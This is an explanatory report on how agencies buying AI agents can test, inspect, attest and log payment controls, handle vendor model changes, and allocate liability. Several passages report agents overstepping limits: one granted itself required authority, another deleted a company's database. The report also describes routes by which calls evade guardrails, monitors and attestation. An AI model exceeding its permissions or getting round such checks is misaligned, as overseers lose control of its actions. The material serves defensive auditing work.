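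In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) make passing such tests a condition for any further evaluation. They checked that their control's code did what its rules required before measuring how agents performed with it, because a good benchmark score cannot make up for a rule that doesn't work. For the same reason, a buyer should not accept a vendor's benchmark results as an excuse for a failed substitution test.

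Madatha warns that a perfect score on planted violations shows only that handwritten detectors catch the inputs they were written to catch. When a vendor supplies the test requests, the agency should add some of its own.

### Which requests to try

A refused $5,000 request proves only that this request fails by this route. The agent may have other ways to move money, such as a refund tool, a function for back payments or a batch upload. The substitute program should try each one.

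Kekatos and colleagues found that three of their own tools could place a medical record without checking whether it was allowed to go there. They found each gap by a different accident, one of them when a live agent performed its steps in an unexpected order. They then wrote a test that tries to place a record somewhere forbidden with every tool that can place one, and passes only if every attempt is refused. They also found that the agent could use a tool to grant itself the authority that a rule required. This is the same kind of problem as the "approved" field, and they fixed it by accepting authorisations only from someone other than the agent.

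Unusual values, like unusual routes, can get a call past a control. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested Oathpost, a system that can apply one policy at four points between an agent and its tools. The four points agreed in almost every case that all of them could handle. The exceptions were generated test cases containing whole numbers of 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) or more. At one point, the software could not process such a number and never checked the call against the policy. Under strict settings the call failed without a record of a decision, while the default settings did not block it.

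Although no claimant is owed 9 quadrillion dollars, an agent might put a very long number in another field, such as a reference. If the software failed in the same way, it would presumably skip the check on the amount too. The program should therefore send long numbers, negative amounts, amounts written as text and missing fields, along with pairs of payments that together exceed $500.

The tester should compare the records as well as the decisions. Shaw broke parts of Oathpost to see whether its tests would detect the faults. In 97 of 217 cases where the software lost part of a request, the decision stayed the same, and only a comparison with the recorded request revealed the fault. A payment service that loses the case number might still refuse a $5,000 payment but later approve the wrong claimant's payment.

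Agents that can run their own code need a broader test, because they may not use the listed tools. *ActPlane* points out that existing benchmarks test controls only where the agent calls a tool, not where it acts indirectly, for example by starting another program. *guardscope* (2026) predicts from a control's source code which of 15 routes the control can check, then runs a fixed set of actions. It compares the control's records with those of the operating system's kernel, the core software through which programs reach files and networks, and classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. A benefits agent with three narrow tools and no way to run code may not need this test, but the agency should confirm that the agent cannot run code.

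### Inspecting keys, settings and code

Test requests cannot rule out a route that nobody thought to try, so somebody has to inspect the system. The best place to start is with its credentials, since a bank login would let the agent bypass the payment service.

He and Yu list the routes an organisation has to find and restrict: direct programming interfaces, command-line credentials, remote sessions, subagents, administrators' software and access tokens inherited from other programs. They warn that a check on the agent's side does not close these routes. The benefits agency can ask its bank who can make payments from the account. If the bank says only the agency's payment service can, every payment has to go through the rule, whatever else the vendor's software contains.

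The auditor can then look for the rule itself. A vendor may have built the agent with a standard software kit and assumed that the kit checks amounts. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined the code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent kit. All three control which tools an agent may use, but by default none of them checks the values in each call against a fixed rule and refuses calls that fail. An agent built with one of these kits might be allowed to use the payment tool with no check on the amount, so the auditor should ask to see the code that the vendor added to check it.

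Some products that appear to turn a policy into code still use a model to apply it. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a system that checks tool calls without a model, describes several. PolicyGuard converts a policy document into checklists, but a language model then checks every call against them. VeriGuard verifies its policy code in advance, then uses a model while the agent runs to match the agent's data to the code's inputs. An auditor should therefore follow the whole path from request to decision and note every model call.

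The settings deserve as much attention as the code:

- **What happens when a check fails.** In Oathpost, an "enforce" setting does not by itself block a call when the policy service is unreachable. The default is to let the call proceed and raise an alert.
- **Whether the system blocks forbidden tools or only hides them.** Millstone and colleagues warn that leaving a tool off the agent's list is not enough if the agent can still call it.
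- **Whether anything enforces the listed permissions.** Madatha reports that several coding tools accept a file of permissions but do little or nothing to apply it while the agent runs.

Even a rule that is plainly in code may be badly written. Aljumaily and colleagues tried 33 forms of attack against four coded monitors. A simple list of permitted tools let through 27, naive checks on the details of each call let through 18, hardened checks let through 6, and a monitor that allowed only what the user's task required let through one. The attacks included writing a number as text, which could also defeat a carelessly written payment rule.

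Inspection is much easier when the buyer owns the system. If the $500 rule is in the agency's payment service, its staff can read the rule, see who can change it, check that the agent's key cannot write to the approvals database, and test the service with a $5,000 request. They do not need the vendor's source code or permission for any of this. The agency still has to trust its own staff and its bank, as it did before.

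### Proving which code is running

When the rule is in the vendor's harness, an auditor may read one version of the code while the vendor runs another. Hardware attestation can reveal the mismatch. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which isolates it even from the machine's operating system. As the program loads, the hardware calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The processor then signs a report containing the fingerprint and a fresh random number chosen by the buyer, so that the vendor cannot reuse an old report. If the fingerprint matches the code the auditor read, the buyer has good evidence that the vendor started that version. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the hardware and its manufacturer.

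*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a working prototype built with OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud. The protected area runs a public program that contains the guardrail and handles everything entering or leaving the agent. The developer's agent loads afterwards and stays private. This suits vendors who want to keep their prompts secret, since they would have to reveal only the guardrail.

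The prototype detected all the simulated tampering, which consisted of 10 changes to the guardrail's code, 100 to the signed report and 100 to the agent's response. Running in the protected area made the agent and its guardrails 25% to 38% slower, and each signed report took another tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one, or about $1,700 a year instead of $90. A benefits agency would probably pay far more to have someone inspect the code.

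Jin and colleagues stress that a valid proof does not establish safety. One of the guardrails they attested was itself a language model, which caught only 54% of unsafe content in their tests. A vendor could therefore prove cryptographically that it runs a control that depends on a model. They also warn that if the measured program has a flaw, the private agent might be able to run commands inside the protected area and bypass the guardrail.

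Attestation covers only what somebody has chosen to measure. One prototype used an outside company's model, so its proof did not cover that model. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a fuller arrangement for a self-hosted model, in which the measured configuration includes the software packages, the start-up commands and the fingerprints of the model's files. Attestation is harder for a typical purchased agent because its parts are spread across several companies. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) explains that present systems let one party verify one protected environment, and that no standard method yet combines such proofs along a chain of agents and tool servers.

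Buyers should also ask what a vendor means by "attestation". *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) uses the term for comparing an agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions before the agent runs. This would catch a changed prompt, but the comparison is done in ordinary software, in a simulation, with no signed report from the hardware. It also happens only once, when a request first arrives, so agents that handle the request later are not checked.

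Even a complete attestation of the harness would leave the most important gap, which is that payments can be made outside the harness. The attestation could prove that the $500 rule is running exactly as written while another program uses a forgotten bank login to pay claimants without the rule being applied.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A tamper-evident log is useful after the fact. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so changing or deleting an old entry breaks the chain. The operator could still rewrite the entire log and recalculate the hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, therefore lets the operator store the latest hash somewhere outside the operator's control. If anyone rewrites the log, the stored hash will no longer match. The buyer or an independent party should hold that outside copy.

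Such a log can show that code refused a $5,000 request on a particular day, but not that every request reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for recording agents' actions, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and guarantees only the integrity of what it records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that a harness kept about itself. The log's hash chain revealed none of them because it was still intact, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

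The benefits agency already has an outside log in its bank statements. A short program can match every payment above $500 to an entry in the approvals database, and add up payments by claim to catch any that were split. Because this covers all 5,000 large cases rather than a sample, the agency doesn't need the 3/n rule. But the check finds an unapproved payment only after the money has gone, and a year without one doesn't show whether code blocked such payments or the model never attempted one.

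### What each method needs and shows

| Method | Access needed | What it shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | Use of the agent | An upper bound on the failure rate, about 3/n after n clean trials | Which layer kept the limit; behaviour in unusual cases, under attack or outside tests |
| Substitution testing | A test environment in which the tester can replace every model | Whether the refusal of a given request depends on a model | Routes and values nobody tried; whether the live system has the same settings |
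| Inspection of the vendor's system | Source code, settings and a list of credentials | Where the rule is, where its inputs come from and which routes avoid it | Whether the vendor runs the code the auditor read; faults the auditor missed |
| Inspection of the buyer's own payment service | The buyer's own systems and its bank's list of authorised users | Whether every payment has to pass the rule | Mistakes in the rule; misconduct by the buyer's own staff |
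| Hardware attestation | Signed reports from the vendor's hardware, and the approved code to compare them with | Which measured code the vendor started | Whether that code is right; anything outside the measured part |
| Tamper-evident logs | The log, and a copy of its latest hash held outside the vendor's control | That nobody has altered the recorded entries since that copy | Actions that never reached the log |

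## What happens when the vendor changes the agent after purchase?

Tests and inspections show how an agent worked when they were done. The vendor can later change the agent without the buyer doing anything, and some of that evidence is then no longer valid. How much depends on what changed and where the limit is enforced. If the benefits agency enforces the $500 limit in its own payment service, its tests of that limit remain valid after the vendor switches models, but if the limit is a sentence in the system prompt, the agency has to test it again from the beginning.

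### What each change does to the evidence

Several companies can change an agent after purchase. The model's developer can retire the model, the vendor can rewrite the instructions or release a new harness, and the supplier of a tool can add functions to it. Any of them can also change a default setting, such as whether a payment goes ahead when the approval check is unavailable.

| What changes | Limit in the system prompt | Coded rule in the vendor's harness | Rule in the agency's payment service |
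|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Test again | Earlier tests stand, unless the rule relies on an "approved" field the model fills in | Earlier tests stand |
| The instructions | Test again | As above | Earlier tests stand |
| The harness | Test again, because the same model may behave differently | Repeat the substitution tests and inspect the new code | Earlier tests stand |
| A tool | Test again | Check that every new route to a payment passes through the rule | Check that the tool has no bank login of its own |
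| A default permission or setting | Test again if it affects what the model can see or do | Repeat the tests, including one with the approval check switched off | Earlier tests stand if the setting is the vendor's |

If a second model reviews the agent's payments, the pair needs new tests when either model changes, because a detection rate measured on one pair may not hold for another.

A vendor cannot edit the agency's rule in the payment service, but it could add a refund tool that bypasses it by paying claimants through a different account. The agency's tests of the rule would still be correct, but its list of ways the agent can access the money would be out of date.

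When the vendor changes the model or the prompt, the agency has to repeat all its trials of an instruction, because earlier clean results do not carry over. Suppose it ran 15,000 clean trials, enough to put the upper bound at one unapproved payment a year. If the vendor made a change every month, the agency would need 180,000 test claims a year to maintain that bound. It could retest a rule in its payment service by repeating a handful of requests.

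A new model from the same developer may well follow the instruction as reliably as the old one, but this is hard to establish. If the old model failed in 0.1% of cases and the new one fails in 0.2%, the agency would need to test each model on about 23,500 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### What GSA's clause requires

GSA's AI clause has three provisions on model changes: access to the successor model, notice of changes that make the system worse, and the government's right to run its own tests. The table compares the text of GSA's March draft with the final September version, as Zava and Will describe it.

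| Term | March draft | September text |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the successor while the old model still runs | At least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, by "reasonable effort" | The same periods, by "reasonable efforts" |
| Another company retires the model | No separate rule | Contractor passes on the notice within five business days and uses best efforts to provide the successor once it is available |
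| What triggers a notice | An "AI service change" that materially increases bias, or decreases guardrails, behavioural constraints, performance or truthfulness | A "material change" with similar effects |
| Deadline for the notice | Seven calendar days after the contractor identifies the change | The same |
| Contents of the notice | The change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and any new limitations or harms | The change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and the harms found |
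| Tools for the government's own tests | Contractor must provide them | Contractor must use best efforts to provide them |

The evaluation period is useful if the agency has its test claims ready. The agency would have to run thousands of simulated claims through the new model, as well as running it alongside the old one on live cases, because only about 410 live claims above $500 arrive in 30 days. Even if the new model handled all of those correctly, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.7%, or about 36 unapproved payments a year. With 15 days of live claims, that upper bound would double.

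The seven-day notice period starts when the vendor discovers that the agent acts differently, which may be long after the vendor changed it. Suppose a vendor changes the prompt on 1 March and does not discover until 1 June that the agent has become less careful about approvals. The vendor could meet the deadline by notifying the agency on 8 June, after the agent had handled about 1,350 large claims. A vendor that tests rarely will also identify few changes, so the agency should specify how soon the vendor must test each new version.

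The March draft required 30 days' notice before the contractor added or materially changed a company that provides the AI system. Alston & Bird, a law firm, reports that the June draft also included 30 days' advance notice. Neither Zava nor Will reports an advance notice requirement in the final text, so an agency that wants one should put it in the order.

### Who decides what is "material"

The contractor first decides whether a change is material, because its duty to notify begins when it identifies a material change. The agency can disagree, and its own tests might give it evidence. If the two sides cannot agree, the contracting officer can issue a decision, which the contractor may challenge before a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims, but this is a slow way to settle whether notice was required.

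GSA's drafts treated the word "material" differently. According to Alston & Bird, the June draft's examples of material changes included adding or replacing a language model and changing the controls that protect data. PilieroMazza, another law firm, read that draft as requiring notice even of routine model updates. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, asked for a standard based on risk instead. Will quotes the September text's trigger as a "material change that materially increases" bias, decreases guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades performance. A vendor could argue that this sets two thresholds, one for the size of the change and one for its effect.

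A vendor that moved the $500 rule from its harness into the system prompt could say that the agent still passes every test. Even if the agent now failed on 0.1% of claims, a run of 300 test claims would show no failures 74% of the time, so the vendor might honestly believe that nothing had got worse.

The agency has the better argument. The clause lists guardrails and behavioural constraints separately from performance, which would add little if only measured performance counted. Removing a rule that stopped a payment whatever the model requested decreases a guardrail, even before anything goes wrong. But the wording is ambiguous, and a contracting officer could accept the vendor's view.

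It would be safer for the agency to define "material change" in its order. The definition could cover any change that affects the component that enforces the payment limit, the source of the approval or any route to a payment, whatever the vendor's test results. The order should also require notice before such a change takes effect. The vendor would then have to report the move from code to prompt without first deciding whether it had made the agent less safe. The agency could compare the changed agent with the original description in its permission record.

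### How long a pinned version lasts

Version pinning means keeping a product on one version until somebody deliberately changes it. Model developers make this possible by giving each version a dated name. They may also offer a general name that moves to a newer version when one comes out. In its 2025 developer documentation, OpenAI recommended that customers pin live applications to dated versions and build their own tests. Google promised in its documentation that year to give two weeks' notice by email before moving a name ending in "latest" to a different model.

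A pinned model version still has an end date. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic gave 61 days' notice when it announced on 30 September 2026 that the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated 29 September 2025 would retire on 30 November. That version therefore lasted about 14 months, so a three-year contract for an agent built on it would have needed at least one change of model.

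Under GSA's five-day rule, a vendor that received that notice would have had until 7 October to pass it on, leaving the agency 54 days. That is enough for a 30-day evaluation if the successor is already available. A vendor using a "latest" name with two weeks' notice could also take five business days, leaving the agency only one week.

Vendors that build on other companies' models have a fair complaint. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government contractors, argues in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that its members often lack the technical access or bargaining power to make a model provider comply. It asked GSA to protect contractors from liability when a provider refuses to change its terms, disclose information or cooperate. The five-day rule partly addresses this concern, since a vendor cannot keep a model running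 after its developer has withdrawn it.

The vendor controls whether it uses a dated model name, how soon it passes on a notice and when it starts testing a replacement, so a buyer can reasonably hold it responsible for those. A vendor that hosts its own copy of an open-weight model can also keep that version running for as long as it chooses.

If the contract fixes only the model version, the vendor can still change the rest of the agent. The contract should also fix the permission settings and the versions of the system prompt, harness and tools. The agency should keep its test claims in its own files, because it could lose its testing tools just when it has a new model to test. Zava points out that OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard and programming interface, which customers use to test models, to shut down on the same day that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due to retire.

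### Detecting a change nobody announced

A buyer can check for an unannounced change of model by comparing the system's current answers with ones it saved earlier. The answers will rarely match word for word, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random. Researchers therefore test whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. It needs a score for how similar two answers are, such as the number of positions at which their characters match. The squared discrepancy is then:

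MMD² = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets came from the same model, an old answer should resemble a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, and the result will be close to zero. The tester can check whether a larger result is due to chance by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and counting how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the original ones.

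With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations, so it caught a typical one about three times in four. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. A provider may compress a model to save money or adjust it for other reasons, so these differences do not prove that any of them had secretly substituted another model.

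A provider can make a substitution harder to detect by switching models for only some requests. If it sends a fraction α of requests to a different model, the squared discrepancy shrinks to α² of its full value, so switching 10% of requests leaves only 1% of it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined this tactic and others in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and found that tests using only text have trouble detecting subtle or adaptive substitutions. The probabilities a model assigns to each word give better evidence, but many services do not provide them.

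False alarms are another difficulty. An agency that ran the test every night at the 5% significance level would get about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changed. It could use a stricter threshold, but would then miss more real changes or need more answers.

These methods are also poorly suited to the $500 limit. They need a reference sample, which the agency would have to collect when it approves the agent. The agency usually sees answers that have already passed through the vendor's harness, so a harmless new template for letters might set off the test. The test could also miss a model that starts paying one large claim in 1,000 without approval while the rest of its output looks the same. If the limit is in the harness, the vendor could delete the rule without changing the model's answers.

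Checking a log of the model version used in each case would be much simpler than statistical testing, and GSA's clause already entitles buyers to summaries of which models an agent used, if the system records them. If the vendor is honest, the log would also reveal accidental changes that nobody had reported. Statistical testing is most useful where the buyer has reason to doubt the log.

### Updates that cannot wait

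Vendors have a strong argument against making every change wait for a customer's approval, because some changes repair dangerous faults. Railway, for example, extended its recovery window after an agent deleted PocketOS's database. A customer whose contract froze the old version for 30 days would have remained exposed to the same accident during that time. Attackers can also study a published fix to learn what was wrong with the older version.

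But an urgent fix can break something else, and a vendor could label an ordinary update "security" to avoid the waiting period. A contract can deal with both problems by pinning every version, with a narrow exception for urgent fixes that repair a specific fault and give the agent no new tools, data or spending power. The vendor could install such a fix at once, but would have to tell the agency within a day, list what changed and keep the previous version available in case the fix caused trouble. New features and cheaper models would go through the normal evaluation period.

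The agency also needs a safe way to work while it tests the fix. If its limit depends on the model, it could withdraw the agent's power to make payments and have officials release payments until the tests are finished. Officials would then have to handle the smaller claims as well as the large ones they are already supposed to approve. If the payment service enforces the limit, the agent can keep paying smaller claims, and the agency can accept most of the urgent fixes without weakening the limit.

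Singapore's IMDA advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and monitor them continuously, because organisations cannot anticipate every risk before deployment. The same approach suits updates. The benefits agency could give the new version 5% of its claims for two weeks, with an official checking every payment, before moving the rest. The trial would include only about ten large claims, so it would catch a badly broken update but not a small rise in the failure rate.

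After any change to the harness, a tool or a setting, the agency or vendor should repeat the substitution tests. After a change to the model or its instructions, they should rerun the full set of simulated claims for every limit that depends on the model. The agency should also regularly send its own payment service a forbidden request, even if the vendor has reported no changes, because the agency's staff can break the rule as easily as a vendor can.

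## Who answers when a purchased agent causes harm?

Suppose the benefits agent pays a claimant $5,000 without approval when the agency owed only $500. The agency can first ask the claimant to repay the extra $4,500, although some benefit programmes waive such debts when the claimant was not at fault and cannot afford to pay. If the agency cannot recover the money from the claimant, it bears the loss unless it can pass it on to the vendor, which depends mainly on their contract and on what an investigation finds.

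| Finding | Records that would establish it | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignored its instruction | The system prompt in use that day; the tool call for $5,000; settings showing that no code checked the amount | Agency, unless the vendor promised the result |
| The harness had a bug | The version of the code that was running; the log of the approval rule's decision; a repeat of the request that reproduces the fault | Vendor, within the limits of the contract |
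| The agency gave the agent too broad a credential | The bank's record of which login made the payment; the powers of that login; the name of whoever issued it | Agency, unless the vendor's instructions called for that login |
| A clerk approved without reading | The approval entry; how long the case was open; what the screen showed; the clerk's caseload | Agency |
| The logs cannot tell | The gaps in the logs; the contract terms on who had to keep them | Agency, unless the contract or a court holds the missing records against the vendor |

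More than one finding can be true at once. For example, the model may have failed to follow its instruction, but been able to cause harm only because the agency had given it a bank login.

### What the contract decides

If the model did not follow its instruction, the agency's claim against the vendor depends on exactly what the vendor promised. The vendor has broken its promise if it said the agent "will not pay more than $500 without approval", whatever the cause, but not if it promised only an agent "instructed to seek approval above $500". The agency has no contract with the model's developer, and a negligence claim against the developer would probably fail. Under the economic loss rule, which most US states apply in some form, a buyer that has lost only money through a faulty product generally has to rely on its contract.

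A bug in the harness gives the agency a better claim, because the vendor wrote the code and a tester can reproduce the fault. But a US federal agency still might not recover the $4,500. The government's standard terms for commercial purchases have long excluded consequential damages for defects in items it has accepted, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. The vendor could argue that it owes only a repair, because the overpayment is a consequence of the defect. To prevent this, the agency should get an express warranty that covers the limit and states that unapproved payments count as direct losses.

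The liability caps in vendors' terms matter less for a single overpayment of $4,500, since it would take 45 of them to exceed a $200,000 cap. The cost of a legal dispute is a bigger obstacle because it would soon exceed the amount overpaid. The agency would probably gain more from a right to deduct unapproved payments from the vendor's next invoice than from a right to sue.

If the payment went through a bank login that the agency gave the agent, the agency could have withheld that access. JPMorgan Chase has taken the same position with its customers, warning on 13 October that those who hand their credentials to an agent would bear the losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The agency would have a better argument if the vendor's installation guide had included an instruction to issue that login, so it should keep a copy of the guide.

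When the logs cannot show which component failed, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. That is normally the party alleging a breach of contract, so the vendor could deny that its software was at fault and the agency would lose.

### What courts have decided so far

The agency is unlikely to escape responsibility to a claimant by blaming the agent. The best-known ruling on this point is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly after a grandmother's death, that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, although the web page the chatbot linked to ruled out applications after travel. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held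 that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

Air Canada also weakened its case by not producing evidence. It relied on terms in its tariff without supplying them, so its contractual defence failed. It was best placed to show what the bereavement fare would have been, but offered no figure, and the tribunal accepted Moffatt's. Lawyers call this an adverse inference, in which the adjudicator assumes that the missing evidence would not have helped the party that failed to provide it. If the benefits vendor held the only logs and could not explain why they were missing, the agency could ask a court to draw the same inference, though the court could refuse.

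Other courts do not have to follow *Moffatt*, and a public body's legal position differs from an airline's. Suppose the agent had also written to the claimant confirming that $5,000 was correct. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that wrong advice from a government employee could not entitle a claimant to a payment that Congress had not authorised. A letter from an agent presumably could not do so either, so a claimant who relied on it could still owe a federal agency $4,500.

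*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a vendor can also be liable to the people its software affects. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform, got none of them, and sued Workday, but none of the employers, for discrimination. Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* recounts that Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the case to proceed in July 2024. Federal employment law covers "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria by rote. In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for older applicants to pursue age claims together. In June 2026, she rejected Workday's argument that California's anti-discrimination laws do not protect applicants in other states, as Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over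 AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports.

The court has not yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked Judge Lin on 10 November to break up the group. Workday argues that it only supplies the software, that employers decided whom to reject, and that each customer switches on and configures the features. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

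*Mobley* would not help the agency recover its $4,500, because the case depends on discrimination law. It could matter if the agent treated one group of claimants worse than others and a similar statute applied. The vendor of an agent that calculates and pays awards would find it harder than Workday to call its product a neutral tool. The agency chose the $500 limit and the code enforces it mechanically, so the vendor's share in the decision would come from the calculation. A finding against the vendor would not release the agency from liability. SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* warns of joint liability, and of disputes between vendors and employers over who must indemnify whom.

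### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Member states apply it through national law. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's version extends to apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

Under the directive, software is a product, and its manufacturer is liable for damage its defects cause, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A company that sells an agent under its own name counts as the manufacturer, whoever built it. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, which could include the model's developer. An agency that develops an agent for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

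The lost $4,500 would still fall outside these rules. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, or the loss of private data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. A claimant who became ill after the agency demanded its money back might therefore try to sue the vendor, but would have to show that the agent lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. It is hard to predict how a court would apply that test to a wrong payment.

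The rules on evidence would greatly help such a claimant. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make a claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets while still using them in the case. It can also require the evidence in an easily understandable form, so a vendor might have to explain its logs as well as hand them over. If the defendant fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

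A court must also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. An agency can't use them to recover lost money, but it could write a similar presumption into its contract. If the vendor failed to produce logs it had agreed to keep, both sides would presume that the vendor's software caused the payment.

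Vendors also cannot use contract terms to limit their liability to injured people, or escape liability because the defect arrived in an update they supplied. If the agency's broad credential contributed to an injury, the vendor would still owe the injured person full compensation, though national law might let it seek part of that compensation from the agency.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

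The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers and deployers of high-risk systems, but breaching them does not by itself entitle a victim to compensation. A provider, usually the vendor, must manage risks, document the system, build in logging and design the system so that people can oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the deployer's duties. As deployer, the agency would have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, monitor it, keep its logs and tell people when it uses AI in decisions about them. If the instructions called for a login that could only request payments and the agency supplied a full bank login, the agency would be in breach.

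An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 set the current start dates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The postponed duties apply to stand-alone systems, such as the benefits agent, from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, as the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* confirms. According to the amending regulation's recitals, a grace period lets a vendor keep selling a design without meeting the new duties if it lawfully sold at least one unit before the deadline. A significant change to the design ends that exemption. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

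The duties depend on what an agent is for. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that agents are not automatically high-risk. An agent that pays a company's suppliers, with the same $500 limit and the same weakness, would probably not qualify as high-risk.

Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. But an injured person has three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive, starting when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. An agency that deletes its logs after six months may be unable to tell what happened if someone sues later.

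### The clerk who clicked "approve"

Suppose the investigation does find that a clerk approved the release of the $5,000 four seconds after opening the case. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) gives a reason to look beyond the clerk for the cause of the loss. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can end up blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's cases include Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand.

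A later case shows that one person can take the blame even when investigators find wider faults. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to counter the complacency that automation causes.

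The benefits clerk could be personally liable for an improper payment, as US federal officials who certify payments can be. The government can relieve officials of liability if they relied on official records and could not have found the error with reasonable diligence, but a four-second approval would hardly count as reasonable diligence.

Yet the agency decided how much time the clerk had. If reading a file takes 15 minutes, reading 20 large claims takes five hours. An agency that allowed one hour a day for this work made careful reading impossible, so its investigators should record the clerk's caseload along with the four seconds.

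More time might not be enough because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students doing a simulated flight task with a usually reliable automated aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. Experience protects people only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

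The evidence from government work is less clear. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. They did not find that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The clerk might therefore have trusted an experienced colleague's calculation just as much. The agency still has a problem, because the clerk is inclined to accept the errors that the approval step is there to catch.

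### When approval is a real control

Approval works only if code holds the payment until the official acts, and the official can see the claimant's letter as well as the agent's summary. The official also needs time to read the letter and the freedom to refuse without being penalised for slow work. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it did. A one-day delay on large payments would make reversal easier, because the agency could cancel a payment before the money left its account.

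An agency also needs proof that its approval step works in practice. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* notes that organisations often offer an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and recording what that person may decide, when they should intervene, where they escalate cases and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

Singapore's IMDA suggests tracking override rates and response times. Response times would reveal the four-second approval, although a clerk who knew they were tracked could leave each file open for ten minutes without reading it. The override rate is informative only if the agency knows roughly how often the agent is wrong. Suppose the agent miscalculates 2% of large claims and officials review 400 in a month. Officials who caught 80% of the errors would correct six or seven, and the chance of their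 correcting none would be about 0.2%, so a month without corrections would be strong evidence that nobody was reading the files. If the agent's error rate were close to zero, the same result would not show whether anyone was reading the files. The agency could estimate the error rate by having a second official recalculate a random sample of claims from the original documents.

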